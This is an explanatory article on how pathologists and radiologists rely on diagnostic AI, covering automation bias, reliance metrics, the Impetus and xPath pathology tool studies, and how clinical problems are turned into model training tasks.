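# Clinicians and AI in medical image diagnosis: specifying the problem, learning the algorithm's limits, and trusting it appropriately

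## What does it mean to trust a diagnostic algorithm the right amount?

Diagnostic algorithms in medical imaging are computer programs that assess images of tissue or the inside of the body. Most are now neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, and radiologists, who diagnose it from X-rays and other scans, increasingly see these assessments as they work. In most uses the clinician still signs the report, so the benefit to the patient depends partly on how often the algorithm is right and partly on what the clinician does when they disagree with it. Clinicians who accept every output adopt the algorithm's mistakes along with its correct answers, but they gain nothing from the software if they ignore it every time.

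### The image and the decision

A biopsy is a piece of tissue that a doctor removes from a patient, often with a needle or through an endoscope. Laboratory staff fix it in formalin to stop it decaying, embed it in paraffin wax and cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, which they lay on glass slides. Tissue that thin is almost transparent, so they stain it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Traditionally, the pathologist then examined the slide under a microscope. In a digital laboratory, a scanner photographs the slide piece by piece at high magnification, and software joins the photographs into a whole-slide image that can contain billions of pixels. The pathologist pans and zooms across it on a monitor. Few algorithms can process an image that large at once, so most analyse small patches and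 combine the results.

A pathologist examines the slide to decide whether there is a tumour, whether it is malignant, what type it is and how abnormal its cells look (its grade). The pathologist may also count dividing cells or estimate the tumour-cell percentage, which is the share of cells in an area that belong to the tumour. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that a molecular test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA to work. A pathologist who overestimates the percentage can therefore send off a sample that contains too little tumour, and the laboratory may then report a false negative that misdirects treatment.

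Radiologists work from images, while pathologists examine the tissue itself. From a mammogram, CT or MRI scan, radiologists decide whether something abnormal is there, how suspicious it looks and whether the patient needs another scan, a biopsy or nothing further. A radiologist who recalls a woman after a screening mammogram is asking for more evidence, not diagnosing cancer. That evidence is usually the pathologist's report, which has fewer checks after it.

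### What the algorithm adds, and when

The algorithm's output may be a label such as "malignant", a score between 0 and 1, a count or a percentage. It may also be a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions the model rated as most suspicious. Sometimes the clinician sees only a reordered worklist, with no assessment.

When the output arrives matters as much as its form. An algorithm used as a first reader examines each image before any clinician does, and its result either determines which images a clinician sees or is used without a clinician's reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, cites a trial in which such a system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist reread the images at the point of care. If a system used this way misses a diseased eye, no specialist is there to catch the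 error.

A concurrent aid shows its output while the clinician is examining the image. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the clinician never forms a fully independent opinion. When the algorithm is used as a second reader, the clinician makes a judgment before seeing its output and may then revise it. This takes longer, and it works only if the clinician examines the image carefully the first time.

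In triage, the algorithm changes the order in which clinicians read scans, for example by moving a head scan with a suspected stroke to the top of the list. If it puts an urgent scan at the bottom, the delay may harm the patient even if the clinician reads it correctly.

### Scoring a reader or an algorithm

To judge whether a reader or an algorithm is right, someone first has to establish the correct answer, which researchers call the reference standard. For a mammogram, it can be a biopsy result or a follow-up period in which no cancer appeared. A biopsy often has no later result to check it against, and the reference standard is then the judgment of a panel of specialist pathologists who have looked at the same slide.

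Specialists disagree, and researchers commonly measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two readers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pathologists each call 90% of slides benign, and they agree on 90 slides out of 100. If they each assigned "benign" at random at that rate, they would agree on about 82. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. When kappa among experts is low, some of an algorithm's "errors" are differences of opinion with the expert panel, and a clinician who overrules a "correct" output may be justified.

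Three further measures describe a test that sorts patients into diseased and healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This measure is closest to the clinician's question, since she sees that a patient has been flagged and wants to know how likely that patient is to have the disease.

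How much a clinician should trust an algorithm depends on where she works. For example, an algorithm might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 patients referred with a suspicious lump, of whom 300 have cancer, it flags 270 of the cancers and 35 of the 700 patients without cancer, so 89% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 people at routine screening, of whom 10 have cancer, it flags 9 of the cancers and about 50 people without cancer, so only 15% of its flags are correct. A clinician who moved from the referral clinic to screening and kept her old level of trust would trust the same algorithm's flags far too much.

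Most women recalled after screening can turn out not to have cancer, even when specificity is high. In a large Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, specificity with AI support was 98.5%. An interim analysis of the same trial reported a recall rate of 2.2% and 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened, or roughly 28 cancers for every 100 women recalled.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers in this field use "trust" to mean a belief about how dependable the algorithm is, and "reliance" to mean what the clinician does with its output, whether adopting it, partly adjusting to it or rejecting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this distinction from older research on automation and point out that either can occur without the other. A bank customer may follow advice from an adviser he distrusts because it seems the best option available,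 or turn down one tip from an adviser he generally trusts. Similarly, a pathologist with forty slides left at six in the evening may accept a cell count from a program she thinks mediocre because a recount would take too long.

Questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to how people act. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how far people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In an online experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an algorithm's verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the algorithm was right, they switched to the correct answer 39% of the time, compared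 with 30% for those who saw no explanation, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Yet their average trust rating was almost the same as the other group's (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

Research on appropriate reliance often uses tasks far removed from histology, such as those involving hotel reviews. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics and found that 20 had used lay people or crowd workers. The concepts apply reasonably well to clinicians, but the percentages may not. The review also explains that a high trust score can mislead even when people report it honestly, because someone may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, which doesn't show that they can spot its errors.

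Trust is calibrated when it matches the algorithm's reliability, both overall and on the kind of case at hand. Matching it to the kind of case is harder. A pathologist may know that a program is right on 95% of slides and still trust it too much on a slide with a rare tumour type that was missing from its training data. According to Sánchez, a clinician with well-calibrated trust should form hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. At the other extreme, the output anchors the clinician's judgment, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a continuum, but nobody has yet studied where real clinicians fall on it.

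Over-reliance means following the algorithm when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right and the clinician is wrong. Both terms describe outcomes, whatever their cause. Over-reliance can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence. It can also occur when a clinician carefully weighs all the evidence in a hard case and still agrees with the algorithm's wrong answer.

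Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis on family doctors and prescribing software, separates two kinds of error caused by automation bias. A commission error is following bad advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the software leaves a small cancer unmarked and the radiologist moves on. Omission errors may be more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. That would make sense, because an unmarked image gives the reader nothing specific to check.

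Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of early information on a later judgment. Rosbach and colleagues treat it as part of automation bias, but it can also affect people who check the algorithm's output. A pathologist who sees "60%" beside a field of cells may examine the field carefully and still estimate 50%, when she would have estimated 35% on her own.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a pathologist reads 100 slides as benign or malignant. For each slide, she writes down her answer, then sees the algorithm's answer and makes a final decision. Her first answers are right on 80 slides, and the algorithm is right on 90. The algorithm is wrong on 6 of the 80 slides she got right, and she switches to its answer on 3 of those. It is right on 16 of the 20 slides she got wrong, and she switches to its answer on 11 of those.

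| Her first judgment | Algorithm | Her final judgment | Slides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 74 | Confirmation |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | She correctly overruled it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | She accepted a useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Shared error |

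Her accuracy rose from 80% to 88% (80 − 3 + 11). A hospital that looked only at that figure would miss that she followed half of the harmful advice and rejected 5 of the 16 useful corrections. She also scored below the algorithm, which reached 90% without her.

If the pathologist had picked the right side in every disagreement, she would have reached 96% accuracy, with only the four shared errors remaining. She would then have met a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes that definition but notes that the literature has not settled on one. A good reason to hesitate over it is that the pathologist does not know at the time which outputs are correct. She disagrees with the algorithm on 22 slides and it is right on 16 of them, so if she has only the two answers to go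 on, her best policy is to defer to it every time, which yields 90%. By the common definition she would then have over-relied on six slides, even though deferring was the better choice on each given what she knew.

To get past 90% she needs something that separates the six from the sixteen, such as a fold in the tissue, a confidence score or a cell type that she knows the program confuses with tumour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its benchmark on this idea, comparing people's performance with the best that could be achieved by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's recommendations. According to Schemmer and colleagues, if an algorithm's errors are random, no one can pick them out, and the only sensible policy is to follow whichever of the two is better on average. If some of the errors are systematic, a person who knows the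 pattern can do better than either the human or the AI alone. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for joint performance above both the human's and the AI's, and by that test the pathologist with 88% has not achieved it.

Researchers report harmful switches like these three in several ways. Each is a negative consultation, meaning that a clinician abandoned a correct judgment for the algorithm's wrong one. The three make up 3% of all slides, 30% of the ten where the algorithm was wrong, and 50% of the six where the algorithm was wrong and the clinician was at first right. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any final agreement with a wrong output counts as over-reliance, so the four shared errors count too and the rate rises to 7 in 10. On those four slides, though, nobody can tell whether the algorithm had any influence.

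Schemmer and colleagues define relative AI reliance as the share of available corrections that the person accepts, here 11/16 or 69%, and relative self-reliance as the share of correct first judgments that the person keeps when wrong advice contradicts them, here 3/6 or 50%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simpler measures, the agreement fraction (final decisions that match the system, as a share of all decisions) and the switch fraction (switches to the system's answer, as a share of initial disagreements). The pathologist scores 92% on the first and 64% on the second, but neither number shows whether she switched when the system was right.

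Published rates of automation bias depend heavily on the denominator. Goddard regards negative consultations, in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving advice, as the clearest measure of this bias. She found four earlier studies of clinicians and computer-based support in which negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of all cases. In her own experiment, 26 family doctors answered 520 prescribing cases with advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and they made such switches in 5.2% of cases, or about 27. Only about 156 cases came with wrong advice, so the rate among those was 17%. The doctors had been right before the advice in about half of all cases. If the same held for the cases with wrong advice, they switched in roughly a third of the cases where they had started with the right answer and received wrong advice. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues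 report for pathologists estimating tumour-cell percentages is also a share of all assisted readings.

Calculating any of these opportunity rates requires a record of the clinician's first judgment. Reader studies, in which clinicians read a fixed set of cases, usually get this record in one of two ways. The clinician may commit to an answer and then see the algorithm's output straight away, a stepwise procedure used in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Or she may read all the cases alone, then read them again with the algorithm after a washout period, an interval of some weeks meant to let her forget them. Committing to a written answer first may make clinicians more reluctant to change their minds than if they had seen the output from the start. After a washout, some of the changes are ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists do not always give the same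 answer when they read a case twice.

### When the advice is a number

For estimates on a scale, such as a tumour-cell percentage, a clinician can move part of the way. Researchers describe the movement with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the algorithm gives 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she kept her first estimate and 1 if she adopted the algorithm's figure.

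The formula breaks down in some ordinary situations. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so cases of perfect agreement drop out of the analysis. When the two are merely close, a small change of mind produces a very large value. For example, with a first estimate of 20%, advice of 22% and a final answer of 30%, the weight is 5. Values can also fall below 0 if the pathologist moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if she overshoots it. Some researchers clip these values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true size of the effect. In their own experiment, they use a normalised version that divides the shift by the sum of the shift and the remaining distance to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the shift. With a first estimate of 20% and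 advice of 40%, a final answer of 25%, which is closer to the advice, scores 0.25, and so does a final answer of 10%, which is further from it.

The weight also does not show whether a clinical decision changed. Rosbach and colleagues use 25% tumour cells as the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% gave the advice a moderate weight of 0.5 but crossed the threshold in the wrong direction, so her case counts as a negative consultation. A colleague who moves from a correct 30% to 55% on advice of 60% has a weight of 0.83 and makes a much larger error, but her case does not count as a negative consultation because she stays above the threshold.

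The best weight to give an algorithm's estimate depends on how accurate it is compared with the pathologist's own. Rosbach and colleagues cite research on advice-taking which found that a weight of about 50% is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, though people typically move only about 30% of the way toward it. Equal weighting makes sense when two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because their average is then more accurate than either tends to be alone. If the accuracies differ, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate is the variance of the pathologist's errors divided by the sum of the pathologist's and the algorithm's error variances, provided both estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated. For example, if the pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best weight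 is 50% when the algorithm's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, 80% when theirs is 5, and 20% when it is 20.

The same program can show all three levels of accuracy in one afternoon, depending on the stain, the scanner and the tissue. The calculation no longer holds when the program's errors tend in one direction. If a field is crowded with immune cells that the program wrongly classifies as tumour, a pathologist who recognises the error should give its figure almost no weight, even if she was right to move her own estimate most of the way towards the program's on a clean slide an hour earlier.

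## How do pathologists and researchers find a gap in practice that an algorithm could fill?

A gap in practice is a task that pathologists sometimes get wrong, do inconsistently or spend too much time on. Researchers look for gaps by comparing readers' diagnoses, auditing past diagnoses, measuring workload, interviewing pathologists and watching them work. These methods reveal different problems. A gap that looks large in the data may make no difference to patients.

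### Comparing readers

To measure disagreement, researchers give several pathologists the same slides. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), Andrew Beck of Harvard Medical School highlighted a study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues. The study found 96% agreement on invasive cancer, which has broken out of the ducts or lobules where it began, but only 48% on benign lesions with atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

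Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a new way to image tissue, cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies after six months. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancer cells still confined to a milk duct) and 53% of benign lesions with atypia. Software that always gave the same answer for the same image would remove this inconsistency, though its answer could still be wrong.

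Estimates of tumour-cell percentage vary widely too. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists independently estimated the percentage on 136 slides, as they would for routine molecular testing. Their estimates correlated weakly (r = 0.32, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) and differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 slides. On one slide, the estimates were 90% and 30%. Four pathologists then estimated the percentage in 20 images, and their estimates for one image ranged from 20% to 80%. None of the four consistently estimated high or low, so a laboratory could not fix the problem by asking one of them to adjust their estimates in one direction.

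Errors in either direction can harm patients. Overestimating the tumor proportion can lead to a false-negative molecular test, as the previous section explained. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* warns that underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy.

Comparing readers with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis* compared the estimates of two pathologists and a trainee with a reference count of the cells. Agreement among the three averaged 0.59 on weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, but each reader's agreement with the reference was only 0.26 to 0.28. Without the count, the researchers would have concluded that the estimates were moderately reliable.

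Comparing generalists with a subspecialist can also show where expert knowledge is missing. Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 for atypical lobular hyperplasia and 0.66 for lobular carcinoma in situ, two related growths in the milk-producing lobules, according to *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies*. But all 610 specimens came from formal requests for consultation or a second opinion, so the sample probably contains many cases that the first pathologist already found difficult. It cannot show what generalists miss without realising it.

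An audit of ordinary diagnoses can find some of those errors. The photon absorption study cites a quality check in which pathologists reviewed breast biopsies before surgery and disagreed with the original diagnosis in 403 of 4,950 cases, or about 8%. Audits find only what the second reader notices, and they often leave the cause unclear, since a tired reader, a poor sample and an unfamiliar lesion can all produce the same mistake. The cause matters because an algorithm that recognises the lesion would not help if the needle missed it.

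### Workload and interviews

Workload data can show which diagnoses take the most time, but not which part of each diagnosis is slow. One Dutch pathologist said that basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, took up 20 to 25% of the department's time and that complete automation would be ideal. Another said that a simple diagnosis took a second or less but the report took a couple of minutes, and complained that "everyone is talking about image recognition". If that is right, an algorithm that recognised the tumour instantly would save the second pathologist very little time.

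Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022) interviewed both pathologists for *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*. Between June 2020 and February 2021, they spoke by telephone with 15 pathologists, 7 laboratory technicians and 2 computer scientists at two Dutch university hospitals. Both hospitals had already moved to digital slides, and half of the 24 interviewees had helped to develop or validate AI.

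Almost all the pathologists expected AI to save time, but they wanted it at different points in the diagnosis. Some wanted software to count dividing cells or mark suspicious areas for them to confirm. Others wanted it to make straightforward diagnoses by itself, draft the report, or sort cases so that pathologists saw only those that needed their judgment. For complex cases, one pathologist wanted help collecting results from different laboratories, a task that need not involve images. A kidney specialist who mostly diagnosed inflammation thought AI would be less useful for that than for diagnosing cancer.

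Most interviewees assumed that the pathologist would remain responsible for the diagnosis and could overrule the software. They cared less about how an algorithm worked than about whether someone had checked its results, although some wanted more explanation if AI were to diagnose a complex disease or predict its course. One pathologist wanted software to point to suspected tumour cells so that nobody had to look at the rest of the sample. This is hard to reconcile with the pathologist's responsibility for the diagnosis, because a pathologist who looks only at the marked areas can reject false alarms but can't find tumour cells that the software missed.

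*How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, an interview study of 20 pathologists and 5 trainees, also found that needs differ by subspecialty. The interviewees wanted to take part in design so that developers would work on pressing problems. But people can be poor judges of tools they have never used, and Drogt and colleagues acknowledge that most of their interviewees knew only the tools they expected to have soon and had to speculate about the rest.

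Surveys reach more people but limit what respondents can say. In *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology*, a 2025 survey, respondents ranked the problems of manual pathology from a list the researchers had written. Such a ranking can show which of the listed problems matter most, but not problems the researchers left out.

### Watching pathologists work: Impetus

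Two projects led by Hongyan Gu at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) show what researchers can learn by watching pathologists. In the first, described in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2021), Gu, Huang and colleagues designed a program called Impetus with a pathologist. They learned from the pathologist that navigating a huge digital slide is a major difficulty, so they built Impetus to suggest where to look first.

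The task was to find breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Impetus divides the slide into small patches and draws boxes around the two largest clusters of patches that look unlike the rest. The pathologist labels a box as tumour or normal, and can draw and label others. Impetus uses these labels to retrain its classifier during the session and displays a map of where it predicts tumour. When its confidence in a slide's diagnosis is high, it fills in the diagnosis itself. At medium confidence it suggests a diagnosis for the pathologist to confirm, and at low confidence it leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist.

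Eight medical professionals from UCLA's pathology department, with between 1 and 43 years of experience, tried Impetus on 12 slides and an ordinary slide viewer on 4. In almost every trial, they went first to the areas the software had boxed. If they found no tumour there, they had no further guidance from the program, and two asked whether they should examine the rest of the slide at all. Some also could not see why the software had chosen a particular area, and one was surprised that it had picked out fat.

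Gu and colleagues had expected pathologists to use the retraining feature to correct the prediction map by labelling more areas, but only one actively looked for areas to label outside the boxes. The others used the map to double-check their own impressions, and when it was wrong they tended to diagnose the slide by hand, which was quicker than teaching the software. Yet all eight had understood the idea of labelling slides to improve the model, and one had said beforehand that he or she would be willing to do it. Researchers relying on interviews alone might have taken that as support for the feature.

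When Impetus reported high confidence, the pathologists quickly accepted its diagnoses of large tumour deposits but rechecked the slides it had labelled negative. A single deposit shows that cancer has reached the node, whereas ruling cancer out means examining the whole slide. Impetus treated the two diagnoses alike because its confidence was high for both.

The participants said that help would be most valuable for small deposits, since they could find large ones quickly by themselves, but Impetus performed poorly on small ones. Gu and colleagues explain that small deposits barely change a patch's colour and that the model ignored where in the node a patch came from, although cancer usually enters at the edge. Impetus also placed its boxes on the two largest clusters, which probably made it more likely to miss small deposits.

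### xPath and the order of examination

For the second project, described in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2022), Gu, Liang and colleagues first watched four pathologists, who had 21 years of experience on average. Each thought aloud while examining a slide of a meningioma, a type of brain tumour, and then answered questions for about 25 minutes. To grade a meningioma from 1 to 3, a pathologist must look for several features at different magnifications, often across eight to twelve slides. One participant said that searching for dividing cells could take a few hours if there was no obvious sign of malignancy.

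The sessions also showed that the grading rules can cause disagreement. A grade 2 tumour has 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten consecutive high-power fields (the area visible at 400-fold magnification), but the guideline does not specify where to choose those fields. Two pathologists can therefore count accurately in different places and reach different grades. A study that recorded only their final grades would not reveal why they disagreed.

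Gu and colleagues concluded that many earlier tools did not fit the order in which pathologists reason. Those tools marked cells or regions and left the pathologist to build a diagnosis from them. Pathologists tend to form a hypothesis early and then look for evidence that supports it or rules it out. They sometimes ask trainees to find particular features and reason from their reports. The team designed its software to do the trainees' task.

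The resulting program, xPath, assesses eight features and shows a suggested grade first. An arrow marks the feature that contributed most to the grade, such as 12 dividing cells in ten fields. The pathologist can open a list of the counted cells, jump to any of them on the slide, and approve it, reject it or mark it as uncertain. Her corrections can change the suggested grade. Because the rule about fields is vague, xPath also finds the ten-field area with the highest count.

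Twelve medical professionals at three US centres tested xPath remotely. Two were attending (senior) pathologists, two were fellows and eight were residents, who are still in specialist training. The researchers assembled six cases from parts of real slides, and each participant graded one with an ordinary viewer and one to four with xPath. They got 17 of 20 gradings right with xPath (85%) and 7 of 12 with the viewer (58%).

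This is weak evidence that xPath improves accuracy. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The test also treats all 32 readings as independent, although some participants contributed several. An expert had made sure that every case included the areas needed for the diagnosis, so the search was easier than in a real case with ten or more slides.

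The three wrong grades given with xPath were all too low. According to Gu and colleagues, the participants had concentrated on the evidence xPath presented and overlooked features it had failed to detect. One said, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes". These are omission errors, as described in the previous section. Gu's team had seen no automation bias with Impetus, and attributed this partly to its poor performance, which led pathologists to distrust it. But xPath suited the way participants worked, and some relied on it too much.

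xPath did not save time either. Participants took 7 minutes 13 seconds per case on average, compared with 5 minutes 56 seconds with the viewer, because they kept their usual routine and checked the software's evidence as well. They nevertheless felt that xPath took less effort, and all twelve preferred it. (The paper gives a mean effort rating of 0.91 on a scale whose stated minimum is 1, so that figure at least must be wrong.) A hospital that asked only for opinions after a trial would have thought xPath faster than it was.

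### Who proposes a project, and who can stop it?

Once someone has found a possible gap, pathologists and computer scientists have to decide whether to build a tool. In *General Roadmap and Core Steps for the Development of AI Tools*, Makhlouf, Salto-Tellez and colleagues (2022) have the pathologist propose the clinical question and the AI scientist choose a method that suits it. The pathologist also checks the slides, advises on how much error is acceptable and reviews the model's results on slides that were not used to train it.

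Scott Doyle, a biomedical engineer at the State University of New York at Buffalo, makes more of the decision at the start. In CAP Today's *Pathologist-computational scientist collaboration* (2022), he describes a checklist for first meetings with pathologists. He asks how many cases they have, how doctors treat the disease now, how accurate current tests are, how accurate a new tool would have to be, and how it would change what happens to a patient. The required accuracy can be low, because a tool that benefits only 60% of patients may still be worthwhile if it improves on current care.

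Neither source gives a formal rule for ending a project, but their questions imply several points at which either side could stop.

| Stage | What the pathologist decides | What the computer scientist decides | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Whether the answer would change care | Whether a model could plausibly provide it | Patients would be treated the same way |
| Data | Which slides are good enough to use | Whether there are enough cases and the team can obtain them | The data are too scarce or too costly |
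| Model | How much error is acceptable | Which method and settings work best | The model cannot reach the minimum accuracy |
| Before use | Whether the tool works in practice | Whether the software fits the laboratory's systems | The benefit does not justify the cost |

Stopping a project late wastes a lot of work. Doyle's team took about a year to finalise data agreements for a project on oral cancer, with a separate agreement for each site. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend collaboration at every step, but they discuss how pathologists will interact with the tool mainly under deployment, after the team has labelled the data and trained the model. The Impetus sessions suggest that teams should raise that question much earlier. In Allerton (2026), *AI in Pathology Fails Without Pathologists*, Diana Montezuma, a pathologist who heads research at the Portuguese company IMP Diagnostics, says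 some early slide viewers lacked basic tools for routine diagnosis because their developers had not consulted pathologists.

A pathologist's proposal can also be too narrow. Michael Feldman, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told CAP Today that colleagues are quick to ask for a solution to their own problem, but a useful model has to work in other hospitals too. Some projects fail even with a good question and a willing team. Feldman says he and his longtime engineering partner sometimes have to drop an idea that did not work and try another.

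### When a measured gap is not a need

Doyle's question about tomorrow's patient rules out some well-documented gaps. He gives the example of tumour size. A computer can measure it, but greater accuracy has no clinical value if the measurement does not change how doctors treat the patient.

The same reasoning applies to tumour-cell percentages. If a molecular test requires 20% tumour cells, two pathologists who estimate 65% and 90% will both send the sample for testing, despite being 25 points apart. If they estimate 15% and 25%, they will make opposite decisions, although they are only 10 points apart. Average disagreement is therefore a poor measure of need, and a better one is the number of samples that readers place on different sides of the threshold. In the digital counting study, one pathologist put 11 samples below 20% and the trainee put 23 there. They must have disagreed about which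 side of the threshold at least 12 samples fell on, about a tenth of the total, so there does seem to be a need here.

The need is less clear for breast atypia. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies on which a local group had disagreed. The researchers chose only cases where further excision found no cancer or remaining atypia and the next annual mammogram was normal. A more consistent diagnosis of atypia would not have caught a cancer in these women, but a confident diagnosis of "no atypia" might have spared them the excision. An algorithm that predicted which women needed more tissue removed would help more than one that reproduced the experts' majority vote. But we can't tell from these cases how often such disagreement is harmless, because the researchers selected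 them for their good outcomes.

Some gaps have a simpler remedy than an algorithm. The Swiss study of lobular lesions cites earlier research in which pathologists correctly identified atypical lobular hyperplasia in 17% of cases and lobular carcinoma in situ in 58%. When the researchers merged the two categories, accuracy rose to 74%. Where doctors would treat both lesions the same way, merging the categories removes much of the gap. A shortage of specialist knowledge may also have a simple remedy, since a hospital with digital slides can send difficult cases to an expert elsewhere.

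The supply of labelled data can also influence which gaps researchers address. Impetus used Camelyon 17, a public collection of lymph-node slides. Gu and colleagues do not say that they chose the task for that reason, but a ready-made dataset makes a project much easier to start, and the tool was best at finding large deposits, which pathologists could find without help. For xPath, no public meningioma dataset covered four of the features, so the team assembled one from 30 slides. The team lacked the data to train models for two other features and used simple rules instead. One of these two was brain invasion, which most participants found quicker to check by eye. The team had included it because the grading guideline lists it, but a feature that matters to a diagnosis does not necessarily need automating.

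### The tools pathologists want and the tools they get

Nobody appears to have asked pathologists what they want and compared their answers with the products on sale, so the recent evidence has to be pieced together from different groups. In *Awareness and Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students and Pathology Trainees*, a 2025 survey of 394 people, 79% saw a use for AI in suggesting which extra stains or tests to order, 75% in detecting abnormalities and 56% in making diagnoses. These answers show what respondents think AI could do, not what they most need, and many respondents were students with no diagnostic workload of their own.

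*Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* reports a survey of 75 experts in computational pathology, the field that develops these algorithms. They thought the most promising future uses were predicting survival, treatment response and genetic changes from ordinary slides. The Dutch interviewees mentioned prediction too, but they talked more about counting, sorting cases and writing reports.

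Products on sale cover part of both lists. For breast pathology, *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026* describes commercial algorithms that detect tumours, help with grading, count dividing cells, assess stains and find cancer in lymph nodes. It adds that no single tool can help with every element of a breast report. A pathologist might therefore need several programs for one case and still have to combine their results, the kind of work one of the Dutch pathologists hoped AI would take over.

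Montezuma doubts that tools for routine tasks will pay for themselves, because pathologists are already efficient and their assessments cost relatively little. She expects more value from algorithms that predict a patient's outcome or response to treatment from information the eye cannot extract. Her argument is strongest for tasks that take seconds and weaker for counting dividing cells across a dozen slides, which can take hours. Even there, a developer would have to show that checking the software's count is quicker than counting manually. Participants in the xPath trial said automating the search for dividing cells would save them time, but the researchers timed only whole cases, which took longer with xPath.

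## How is a clinical problem turned into something a model can be trained on?

The pathologists who tried Impetus wanted help with small deposits of cancer in lymph nodes. To train a model for this, researchers need thousands of images, each paired with the answer the model should give, and a score for comparing one version of the model with the next. Turning the request into training examples involves a series of choices, most of which depend on both the pathologist's and the researcher's knowledge.

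### The decision the software should change

Software that analyzes lymph node slides could mark areas for the pathologist to check, move suspicious slides up the worklist, or clear negative slides without a pathologist looking at them. The same neural network could do all three jobs, but a missed tumor deposit would delay the diagnosis if the network only ordered the worklist, and would leave the cancer undiagnosed if it cleared slides by itself. The pathologist knows how each mistake would affect the patient, and the researcher can estimate how often a model trained on the available slides would make it.

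Regulators call the job a device is meant to do its intended use. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), puts intended use first among its ten principles and asks developers to draw on several disciplines throughout a product's life. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, a draft from April 2026, asks manufacturers to start planning by studying current care, the workflow and users' needs, and to consider whether simple rules would work better than an AI model. They should also choose performance measures and pass marks at this stage, because both can affect which data they collect. The draft suggests that clinicians help label the data and look for possible biases, but it states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so manufacturers do not have to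 follow it.

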